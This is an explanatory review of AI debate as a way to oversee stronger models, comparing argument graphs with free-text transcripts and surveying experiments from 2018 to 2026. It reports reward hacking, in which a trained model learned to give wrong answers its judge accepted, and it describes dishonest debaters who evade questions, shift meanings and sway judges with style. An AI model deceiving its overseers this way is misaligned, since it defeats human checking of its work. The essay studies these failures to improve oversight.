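# Structured argument graphs and free-text transcripts for judges of AI debates

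## AI debate and the two kinds of record a judge can read

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever has to check their work. Two models, usually copies of the same one, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method as a way to train models. Each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One side's win is the other's loss, and the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts over many questions.

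Developers want such a signal because judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was getting better at producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. When a second copy of the model argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the true answers, which an overseer would not have in the cases that matter, reached 77.3%.

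In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the judge rules only on whether the final answer is correct, so a solution with the right answer should win even if its reasoning is poor. Irving and colleagues suggested a looser instruction, to pick whoever said "the most useful true thing". Neither instruction gives credit for eloquence, and debate works only if the side with the truth usually wins. Irving and colleagues expressed this condition as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regarded as something to test in each setting.

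Recent tests have gone better for human judges than for model judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and a limit of 100 words a turn. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, the usual comparison condition, in which one model argues for an assigned answer with no opponent, did not improve human judges' accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among model judges given no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

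### One debate, two records

All of these judges read prose. So did the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters wrote free text, quoted evidence from a source and answered the judge's questions. A record of this kind, the debate as running prose turn by turn, is a transcript. Take the question "Did the pump fail because its seal was worn?", with debater A arguing yes and debater B arguing no. A short transcript might run like this:

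> Debater A says, "Yes. The maintenance log shows that the seal was past its service life, and a seal that old is worn." Debater B answers, "An inspection after the failure found the seal intact. The log shows only its age." Debater A replies, "The inspectors looked only at the outer face."

A claim graph holds the same debate as short statements with links between them:

| Claim | Made by | Link |
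|---|---|---|
| 1. The pump failed because its seal was worn. | A | none: this is the point in dispute |
| 2. The log shows the seal past its service life. | A | supports 1 |
| 3. Inspection found the seal intact. | B | attacks 1 |
| 4. The inspectors looked only at the outer face. | A | attacks 3 |

Here, a claim is one short statement that can be true or false, and each claim is a node of the graph. A support link runs from a claim to another that it gives a reason to believe, and an attack link runs from a claim to another that it gives a reason to doubt. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that organises discussions between models in this way, treats support and attack as two sets of ordered pairs. For the pump, the support set is {(2, 1)} and the attack set is {(3, 1), (4, 3)}. *ARGORA* also requires the graph to be a tree, in which every claim has exactly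 one parent, the claim it answers, except the root, which answers nothing. The pump graph is a tree with claim 1 at its root. If debater A also wanted claim 4 to count against another finding by the same inspectors, claim 4 would need two parents, and A would have to write it twice or give up a link.

A person can look at a drawing of the graph, but a language model usually gets the graph serialized as text. For the pump, that could be "claim 1: (claim 2, support), (claim 3, attack); claim 3: (claim 4, attack)", together with the wording of the four claims. This format is called an adjacency list. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had models use it to write down the links they found in a debate. They also removed the links from existing debate graphs and gave the models a numbered list of the arguments in order, so the models had to infer any connections from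 the wording.

Debater A's case depends on the words "a seal that old is a worn seal". They are easy to find in the transcript but missing from the graph, where the link from claim 2 to claim 1 shows that the seal's age is a reason but not why. Someone could add the missing step as a separate claim, but only after noticing it. The graph does make it clear that nobody attacked claim 2. The log and the inspection can both be right, because a seal can outlast its rated life. A judge who sees this will stop weighing one document against the other and ask whether this seal had worn.

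### Four things that "using a graph" can mean

People who report that a graph helped a debate, or failed to, may have quite different interventions in mind.

A debate protocol can require the debaters to write their arguments in a structured form. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) had three models discuss medical questions under a rule that every step state a CLAIM and a GROUND (a named medical fact supporting the claim). In the debate round, each model also had to take a STANCE (agree, disagree or extend) on a particular claim by another model. For each version of the system, Wang and Yang examined the 50 correctly answered questions on which the models' reasoning matched least. Without the rule, the models cited conflicting facts in 2 of those cases on one question set and 1 on another. With the rule, the counts were 12 and 15. Wang and Yang interpret the additional conflicts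 as contradictions that vague prose would have hidden. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points with one underlying model and 6 with the other, but neither change was significant.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, gave a group of models a vocabulary of 14 moves, such as PROPOSE and CHALLENGE. On 40 non-routine tasks, the group scored 0.95 points higher than models debating freely. But a single model outscored the structured group by 0.60 points over all 45 tasks, using about 1/62 as many tokens.

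With extraction, the debaters write prose and a program turns it into a graph afterwards. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) does this with a series of model calls that pick out the argumentative parts of a text and infer how they relate, along with steps that enforce a consistent graph structure. The graph's accuracy then depends on how the extractor interprets the text. If it attached the pump inspection to claim 2 instead of claim 1, a judge would see debater B disputing the log, which B never did.

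A graph can also be just a way to display an argument to the judge. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people a model's explanation of its own answer, either as text or as an interactive graph. Their program built an argument map first and derived both versions from it, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the display. On verbal puzzles, the graph helped people match their trust to whether the model was right, though they found it took more effort to use. On visual puzzles, the graph made this calibration worse, but people liked it more. Neither condition included an opposing debater.

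Finally, a formula can make the decision. An argumentation framework is a claim graph plus a formal rule for which claims stand, or how strongly. Jin and colleagues give every claim a base score between 0 and 1 and compute its final strength from the strengths of its supporters and attackers. They also run a model judge that sees the main arguments and a compressed transcript, but not the graph or its scores. Under certain conditions, the judge's view can override the formula's result. *GRASP* (2026) ranks arguments only by how they interact. Its dataset of machine-written arguments on 50 real debate motions is meant to separate attack and defence from rhetoric and style, and is explicitly not meant to model persuasion.

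An experiment on one of these uses does not settle the others, because each use changes a different step. Graphionale's readers might do well with graphs even if debaters who had to write in nodes left out their best point. A formula might rank clean, machine-written arguments sensibly but go wrong on a graph that an extractor had garbled. Many of these systems also differ from debate as a form of oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from multi-agent "debate", in which several models talk in rounds and then vote. Wang and Yang's models voted, and Prakash's worked towards a joint decision. No model in either experiment had to defend a wrong answer to a judge, so neither result shows how well a format works when one side is trying to mislead.

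### The case for imposing a graph, and the case for prose

Whoever wants to impose a claim graph on a debate has to accept five premises:

1. A judge understands more when the dependencies between claims are visible.
2. Fixed claims stop a debater from shifting meaning in mid-argument.
3. Short claims strip out persuasive style.
4. A judge can assess an argument part by part without loss.
5. The structure helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one.

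The case for prose, in the same number of words:

Readers can follow a free-text transcript without training, and debaters can pin down meanings by asking each other questions. A judge can learn to discount style, and some style makes an argument clearer. Many arguments hold up only when considered as a whole. Any fixed format also gives a dishonest debater new rules to learn and exploit.

Most of the support for making dependencies visible comes from education and group deliberation, where people have long drawn argument maps. Wang and colleagues point out that prose is linear, so the reader has to rebuild an argument's branches from the sentences. They also warn that a graph may make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is. Ten people tried an early version of their interface, and several complained that it was cluttered or that the nodes were so wordy that they were reading the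 text again. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes in each. The pump graph fits easily within that limit, but a long debate with many strands may not.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) presents a working model of how a debate record might keep meanings fixed. Its system classifies each sentence as a move, such as claim, why, concede or retract, and keeps a commitment store, a running list of what each debater has asserted and not withdrawn. If debater A asserted that the seal was worn and later said only that it was old, "worn" would stay on the list until A retracted it. The dialogue ends if a debater retracts their opening claim. But the system relies on a language model to decide whether two differently worded commitments mean the same thing, so a dispute about meaning can return at that point.

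There is good evidence that style sways judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which means stating a conclusion early so that later evidence counts for less. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and that side was as often wrong as right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure describes tricks already known to work on some judge. Short claims would not necessarily remove these tricks, because a word limit prevents added length but a fallacy such as a false dilemma can fit into a dozen words.

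Short replies have drawbacks too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from making some points with enough nuance and clarity, even where a fuller explanation could plausibly have helped the judge.

Irving and colleagues gave the main argument for judging in parts. They observed that a long chain of reasoning can become a shallow tree if the debater states the conclusion of the first half and the two sides then choose which half to examine. In their example, Alice says how many primes there are up to some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, she is lying about at least one half, so Bob picks that half, and they keep halving until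 the judge has only one number to check. Splitting the problem loses nothing here because whether one half's count is correct doesn't depend on the other half. Judging whether the log, the inspection and the pump's repair history together make a worn seal likely is different, because each piece of evidence changes how much the others should count.

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes an agenda by Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham that favors prose. The agenda specifies "no externally-imposed structure" and a single linear transcript that the judge evaluates as a whole. Debaters and judge work out their own norms through training, and a debate may end undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Bowman and Lanham expected this to be less brittle than a tree-structured debate, but accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and others might be impossible.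 In the update's experiment, 50 steps of training raised a judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% on questions about passages it could not see, while a judge that read no arguments stayed near 67%. This is some evidence that judges of prose can improve with training, though the experiment did not test argument graphs.

The premise about honest and dishonest debaters matters most, because the other four could all be true without helping the judge. A lying debater can also benefit from clearer dependencies, steadier meanings and plainer claims. Irving and colleagues claimed that debate in general favours the truth. Imposing a graph makes sense as a safety measure only if it increases the truth's advantage, and measuring this requires questions with known answers, debaters who are trying hard to win, and the same debate in both formats.

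## How debate formats have moved between structure and free text since 2018

In the first version of AI debate, Irving and colleagues treated the full reason for an answer as a tree containing every relevant point, every reply to each point, and every reply to those replies. Nobody could read the whole tree, so two strong debaters follow a single path through it, each choosing the best next statement, and the judge reads only that path.

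"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) uses the choice of a holiday as an example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, believing no further statement would change the judge's mind. Neither lists beaches or temperatures. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. She also needs to refute only one of Bob's points, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for any point they fail to answer.

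Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two strong players finish a game, and the result is evidence about the opening. They formalized the argument by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If one debater makes a single statement x and H checks it, debate can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts". These make up the class NP. An opponent's reply y extends this to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there is an x that H accepts whatever the reply". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a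 computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that debaters always find the best move. In the proof, debate's power comes from the back-and-forth, which matters for later experiments in which extra turns made no difference.

The same paper tests one structural rule in a small experiment. Two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. In one version, the lying player had to name a false digit before the game began. In the other, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so the lie could change during the game. Committing in advance clearly hurt the liar. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit and 74.4% when the liar did not. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. But the players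 were a search algorithm, and a pixel can't be false or vague, so the game leaves out most of what makes a verbal commitment hard to enforce.

### Rules against evasion, 2019 to 2020

Human debaters were much worse than the theoretical ones at staying on one path. *Writeup*, published in 2020 by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. An honest debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who didn't know the physics had to choose. One puzzle asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

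The team began with free-text debates, in which debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters and crowdworkers judged the transcripts. When the results were poor, the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. The dishonest debater would ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or respond with a new question, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Often, the dishonest debater also broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true claims within that framework, which left the honest debater attacking the framework instead of presenting a better one.

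The team responded with a set of rules. A round went like this:

1. Both debaters write at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, and the whole argument has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater can object to the other's claims, or to the way they fit together, in another 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
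4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round. In the experiments, the dishonest debater chose which one, so that the rules would have to work in an unfavourable case.
5. The rounds end at a fixed depth, or when nobody challenges an objection. The judge then decides the last disagreement, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Debaters wrote at the same time and had equal space to build a case and to attack one, so that neither side would gain an advantage by going first or last. The other steps dealt with evasion. A debater who ignored an objection conceded it, and one who challenged it might have to defend that single point for the rest of the debate.

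Barnes and colleagues illustrate the process with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. In the next round, the dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater objects that there are four. In the last round, they disagree about whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which the judge can check directly. Debaters in this format build a graph of claims linked by support or objection, but the judge sees only the branch they argued over, written out as text.

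Barnes and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions. They told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, to accept any claim both sides agreed on, and to rule against a debater whom strong evidence showed to be lying or misleading. They thought spotting a lie would be easier than weighing two complete arguments. The assumption can be false in training, when both models might lie, and Barnes and colleagues said they hadn't fully worked out its effects there.

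Limiting claims to 250 characters often left them ambiguous enough for a debater to change what a phrase meant from round to round. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination. Instead of making an argument, a debater could ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy knew nothing about later rounds, so it couldn't adjust its answer to suit them. The debater could ask the question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. In the primes example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" includes. The copy has to pick a definition, and the opponent can no longer count 5 in both halves of the range. Barnes and colleagues showed that in theory cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE. Because people can't be copied, they suggested having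 a teammate leave the room and return to answer based only on the debate before they left, though they hadn't tested this.

More rules followed in 2020. True claims could still mislead when combined, so each round began to include a question about which side's answer was better given everything in that round. A dishonest debater could also return to the same question indefinitely, so the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next.

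It is hard to say how much any of these rules helped, because the team gave up statistical comparisons with baselines to revise the format quickly. Their case for each rule rests on what they saw in their own debates. The evidence that free text failed is stronger than the evidence that the structure worked, since free text still failed after they replaced careless judges with capable ones. But that failure occurred on puzzles where the judge had no evidence beyond what the debaters said.

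### The return to prose, 2022 to 2023

The next experiments used prose and mainly tested whether arguments helped a reader at all. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of long passages, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They paid 14 professional writers to argue for the right answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters and to attach one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and excerpts, so the excerpts helped and the arguments had no clear effect.

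Each writer had argued independently, with no chance to criticise the other side. Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was why the arguments didn't help, so they ran a second experiment. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a counter-argument to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision, with the option to abstain. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Paying judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure lowered all three figures but didn't make the arguments any more useful. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant.

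After these results, the Anthropic and NYU agenda, which Bowman and Lanham had written up by 2023, made the absence of rules a defining feature rather than returning to rules like OpenAI's. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described the agenda as having gradually grown as a fork of the line of work that includes Irving, Christiano and Amodei's paper. According to the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, the agenda also doesn't ask the judge to focus on a single crux. This could make debate less brittle. Under OpenAI's rules, the entire debate depends on its last disagreement, so if the debate narrows to the wrong point, or the judge misreads the one short claim at the end, the rest of the argument can't make up for it.

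Bowman and Lanham's agenda gave up a shortcut from the 2018 scheme, in which the judge can treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as evidence that the claim is true. That shortcut lets a short exchange stand in for an enormous tree of arguments. Under the agenda, a debater wins only by making a complete case. Bowman hoped that whenever people relied on an answer, a human would ultimately have understood fully why it was correct. Letting the judge leave a debate undecided also reduces the danger from obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many plausible steps that neither side can point to the faulty one. But some correct answers have justifications that are too long for anyone to read, a limitation that Bowman and Lanham accepted. The agenda trains the judge on questions with known answers.

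Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested a version of this format with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on the NYU debate team, to argue and judge difficult QuALITY questions. The judges never saw the stories the questions were about. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the interface highlighted the quotations so that judges knew they were exact. After simultaneous opening statements, the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Judges' scores depended on the probability they gave to the correct answer, with a small deduction for each extra round so that they would stop when another round no longer seemed worthwhile.

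Judges of human debates were right 84% of the time, against 74% for consultancy, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing: judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated.

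Michael and colleagues give several reasons why they might have succeeded where Parrish and colleagues did not. Their judges could ask questions, debaters knew an opponent could expose a lie in a later round, and nobody could get the answer by skimming the story. They also dropped Irving and colleagues' rule that a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie, because an honest person can misread a story. Judges mostly punished obvious lies anyway. This fits the agenda's idea that norms can develop without formal rules, though at least once an honest debater decided lying was the best tactic.

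Their analysis of the mistakes shows that prose still had some of the problems that OpenAI's rules had targeted. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 21% the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent. A display that marked unanswered objections might have helped with some of these cases. In 46%, however, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and drawing links between the claims would not have supplied it. (A single debate could have several kinds of error.)

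Because of these results, Michael and colleagues recommended that future debates use free text and that the judge decide from the whole transcript. They didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but they noted that the OpenAI experiments used trickier questions, had no source text to quote, and didn't let the judge ask questions.

### Model debaters, and whether more rounds help

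When models took over as debaters, the format became simpler again. In early attempts at Anthropic, models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The experiment in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* therefore used only opening statements, in which each debater tried to anticipate the obvious objections without seeing the other's statement. A program checked every quotation against the hidden passage, and the judge was told to trust only those that passed. Judge accuracy improved with training in this format, so a debate can be of some use even without rebuttals.

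*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive test of prose debate in this period. It used nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the source text, all the judges except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than by answering on their own. Where the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than without one, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

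Kenton and colleagues also found that cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did having debaters write simultaneously rather than in turn. They left out questions from the judge because an earlier study by Khan and colleagues had found that these didn't help. They saw the result on rounds as a mildly negative sign for debate, since a debater can expose a lie in later rounds, but thought that models trained to debate might learn to use those rounds better.

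In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models learned to debate against copies of themselves, and an additional model learned to debate for a single turn only. Judges were as accurate on one-turn debates as on two-turn debates, although they saw different amounts of material. Longer exchanges might still help, since the two formats differed by only one turn.

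*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of full debates with opening speeches. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy acted as critic. The critic could agree or disagree, so neither model had to defend an answer that it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. It scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they recognise correct and incorrect solutions. Judges scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the pairs. For the other two, the differences were +1.4 and -0.2 points, neither significant.

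When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and showed judges only the solution and the critic's opening position, the judges did as well as with the full debate. Nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique. The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge treated its objection as something to check. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges were much less likely to verify a solution once a critic had commented on it, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. A claim graph would record the critic's attack on the solution but would not show whether the attack is sound. The study left open whether rebuttals are valuable during training, when a critic who expects a reply might learn to make fewer bad objections.

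If one critique gives the judge most of the benefit of a debate, there is little for a graph to organise, because an answer and a few objections fit into a paragraph. The case for a graph is stronger for long exchanges, where readers lose track, but long debates between models have so far produced no measurable gain over short ones. Longer debates may help more when the debaters are human. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had stopped after a single round, before anyone could refute a lie in the opening statements.

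The debates in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study had three turns on each side. They helped human judges but gave mixed results with weaker models. The study's 507 participants took part in five separate human experiments, so the gain from reading a debate (p = 0.028) comes from only some of those participants. In another of the experiments, judges read a debate on one point and answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 this is no evidence that what they learned carried over. The best human result came from groups that used weighted voting, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No group method significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even as the number of judges grew.

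### The structure that stayed in the prose

None of these formats was entirely free-form. Carro and colleagues, for example, required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with a general position on the topic. Without this rule, models trained to be truthful might have ended up arguing for the same view in different words. The table compares the main formats.

| Format | Limits on the debaters | Evidence the judge can rely on | What the judge decides |
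|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digit game | One pixel a turn, four or six in total | The revealed pixels | Which of two digits fits the pixels better |
| Barnes and colleagues | 250 characters of argument and 250 of objections a round, up to a fixed depth | Exact references to earlier text, and answers from cross-examination | The last disagreement |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | One argument of 500 characters | Excerpts with links to the story | Which answer is right |
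| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a turn, for as long as the judge wants | Highlighted quotations, up to 250 characters a turn | How likely each answer is, given the whole transcript |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Three rounds | Checked quotations, on reading tasks only | Which answer is right, given the whole transcript |
| Carro and colleagues | Three turns of up to 100 words | None | Which statement is right, given the whole transcript |
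| Elasky and colleagues | A solution and two rounds of speeches | The problem and the proposed solution | Whether the solution is correct |

Verified quotations have the best support of these features. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, excerpts improved accuracy but arguments didn't, and workers who said they had read the excerpts did significantly better than those who hadn't. Some of this benefit surely comes from the information in the quotations, which would be there in any format. But marking quotations also separates what a debater has shown from what a debater merely asserts. A plain transcript doesn't make this distinction, and a claim graph does so only if its nodes are labelled as evidence. Michael and colleagues used an interface slightly closer to a graph. It listed all the quotations next to the transcript, in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges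 follow long debates, but the study didn't test the list separately.

The other limits are mostly meant to hold the judge's attention. Carro and colleagues chose 100 words a turn to keep people reading, and Michael and colleagues' deduction for extra rounds kept debaters from gradually revealing the entire story. Like OpenAI's 250-character rule, such limits can leave a debater without room to explain a concept properly. A judge who can ask a question can get around this, but in most of the model experiments the judge only reads.

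In these experiments, researchers compared debates with consultancy, with judges working alone, or with shorter debates, but never showed judges the same arguments as both prose and a graph. The closest comparison is OpenAI's change from free text to recursive rules, but the team also changed the judges, the questions and the measure of success over the same period. OpenAI's difficulties with prose aren't comparable with the 84% at NYU either, because the NYU judges could ask questions and see exact sentences from the story, while OpenAI's early judges had to decide between two explanations of a physics problem with no text to check them against. Either difference could account for much of the gap in how well free text worked.

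## What people understand from an argument graph and from prose

No debate experiment has directly compared argument graphs with prose. The evidence that people understand more when they can see how claims depend on each other comes partly from experiments in which people checked a model's explanation of a single answer. The rest comes from teaching, where people have used argument mapping (drawing an argument as boxes joined by arrows) for almost 200 years.

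### How a diagram can help a reader, or get in the way

Prose is linear, so a reader who meets an objection on the third page has to remember which claim on the first page it was aimed at. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) argue in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* that this forces people to stop taking in new material while they piece together the argument so far. On a map, the objection sits beside its target and its colour shows that it is an objection, so the reader doesn't have to remember the connection. Maps are also better for showing several layers of reasons, which are awkward to express in sentences.

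The first drawback of argument graphs is that readers have to learn the notation. Dwyer and colleagues' students had read prose all their lives but had heard only one 50-minute lecture that covered argument maps. Large maps are also hard to navigate. In *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022) tried mapping a scientific dispute for policymakers. They judged that Rationale, a well-known mapping program, shows a few claims clearly but doesn't scale well to larger debates. Another program, Debategraph, shows only one claim and its neighbours at a time, which keeps the screen readable but means readers have to remember everything else.

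Connecting words such as "unless", "even so" and "in most cases" show how far a reason supports a claim, while a plain support link looks the same whether the reason proves the claim or barely favours it. Some mapping conventions restore part of this information, though readers have to learn each one. In the maps that students drew for *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018), claims that work only in combination share a bracket labelled "because", and independent reasons get separate brackets. A dashed border marks an assumption that the author never stated, and a thicker line marks a stronger reason. In a map of the pump debate, the log entry about the seal's age would share a bracket with "a seal that old is worn", and debater B could attack the second claim directly.

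### Graphionale

The most careful comparison of the two formats is the Graphionale experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used verbal and visual puzzles. The verbal puzzles came from a set of reasoning tasks designed to be hard for language models. In the easy kind, the solver uses a list of someone's activities to work out when that person could have gone to the park. In the hard kinds, the solver puts seven objects in order from clues or tracks seven objects through a series of swaps. The visual puzzles were grids of shapes with one panel missing.

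For each puzzle, GPT-5.4 built a map of premises, intermediate conclusions and a final answer, joined by support and objection links. The graph version shortened each claim to a few words, showed the full sentence when the reader hovered over it, and let the reader collapse branches. The text version presented the same map in short sections with headings and bullet points, and used connecting words such as "because" and "however" that the graph left out. Text readers therefore got unusually tidy prose.

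Each of the 204 participants saw one format and one kind of puzzle. For each of 15 questions, they gave an initial answer, read the explanation and then gave a final answer. For five of the questions, the researchers had picked a wrong option at random and asked the model for an explanation justifying it. This is close to consultancy, except that nobody had trained the model to persuade.

Wang and colleagues used four measures. If the right answer is option 5 and the explanation argues for option 3, a person who chooses 3 has over-trusted the explanation, a person who chooses 5 has corrected its error, and a person who chooses 2 has done neither. Under-trust means rejecting an explanation that was right. Appropriate trust is the share of all questions on which a person accepted a right explanation or rejected a wrong one. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower graph readers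 scored than text readers.

| Measure | Out of | Verbal, all questions | Verbal, hard questions | Visual, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | All explanations | No significant difference | +5.7 (p = 0.064) | -16.5 |
| Over-trust | Wrong explanations | -14.4 | -19.9 | No significant difference |
| Under-trust | Right explanations | No significant difference | No significant difference | +18.6 |
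| Error correction | Wrong explanations | +12.7 | +18.2 | -23.3 |

On hard verbal questions, graph readers fell for wrong explanations less often. Each person saw only four hard questions with wrong explanations, so a drop of 20 points means that the average graph reader fell for about 0.8 fewer of the four. The finding that the graph made no difference on easy verbal questions is weaker, because only one easy question had a wrong explanation.

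On visual puzzles, readers did worse with the graph at both levels of difficulty. Two coders had examined 60 explanations of wrong answers before the experiment, and the flaws they found suggest why. On the verbal puzzles, the most prominent fault was a bad inference from correct premises, which a reader can catch by comparing a box with the boxes that lead into it. Explanations of the visual puzzles were especially likely to contain false statements about the picture. The links between such statements can be sound, so a reader has to check the picture to catch the error. Wang and colleagues think the graph hindered people because they had to translate shapes into abstract statements and hold the grid in mind while reading the boxes. Graph readers also spent less time on each visual question (28.2 seconds against 36.7), which the researchers interpret as a sign that they wrongly felt they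 had understood.

People's opinions of the formats showed the opposite pattern. On a seven-point scale, graph readers of verbal puzzles were less satisfied than text readers by 0.76 points and found the task more demanding by 0.53. With visual puzzles, graph readers were more satisfied by 0.74 points and more engaged by 0.99, although they too found the task more demanding. Each person saw only one format, so the ratings are not direct comparisons of the two. Some of the dissatisfaction may have come from the graph making the AI's errors easier to notice. One verbal reader complained that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic," and stopped trusting the AI. Choosing a format for judges by asking which one they like would clearly be a mistake.

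The graph's benefit on verbal puzzles was concentrated in people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Wang and colleagues measured it with four statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun." Among people in the upper half of the scale, the graph reduced over-trust on these puzzles by 19.5 points. It also raised error correction by 15.2 points, though this effect was just short of significance (p = 0.052). People in the lower half showed no reliable difference between the formats.

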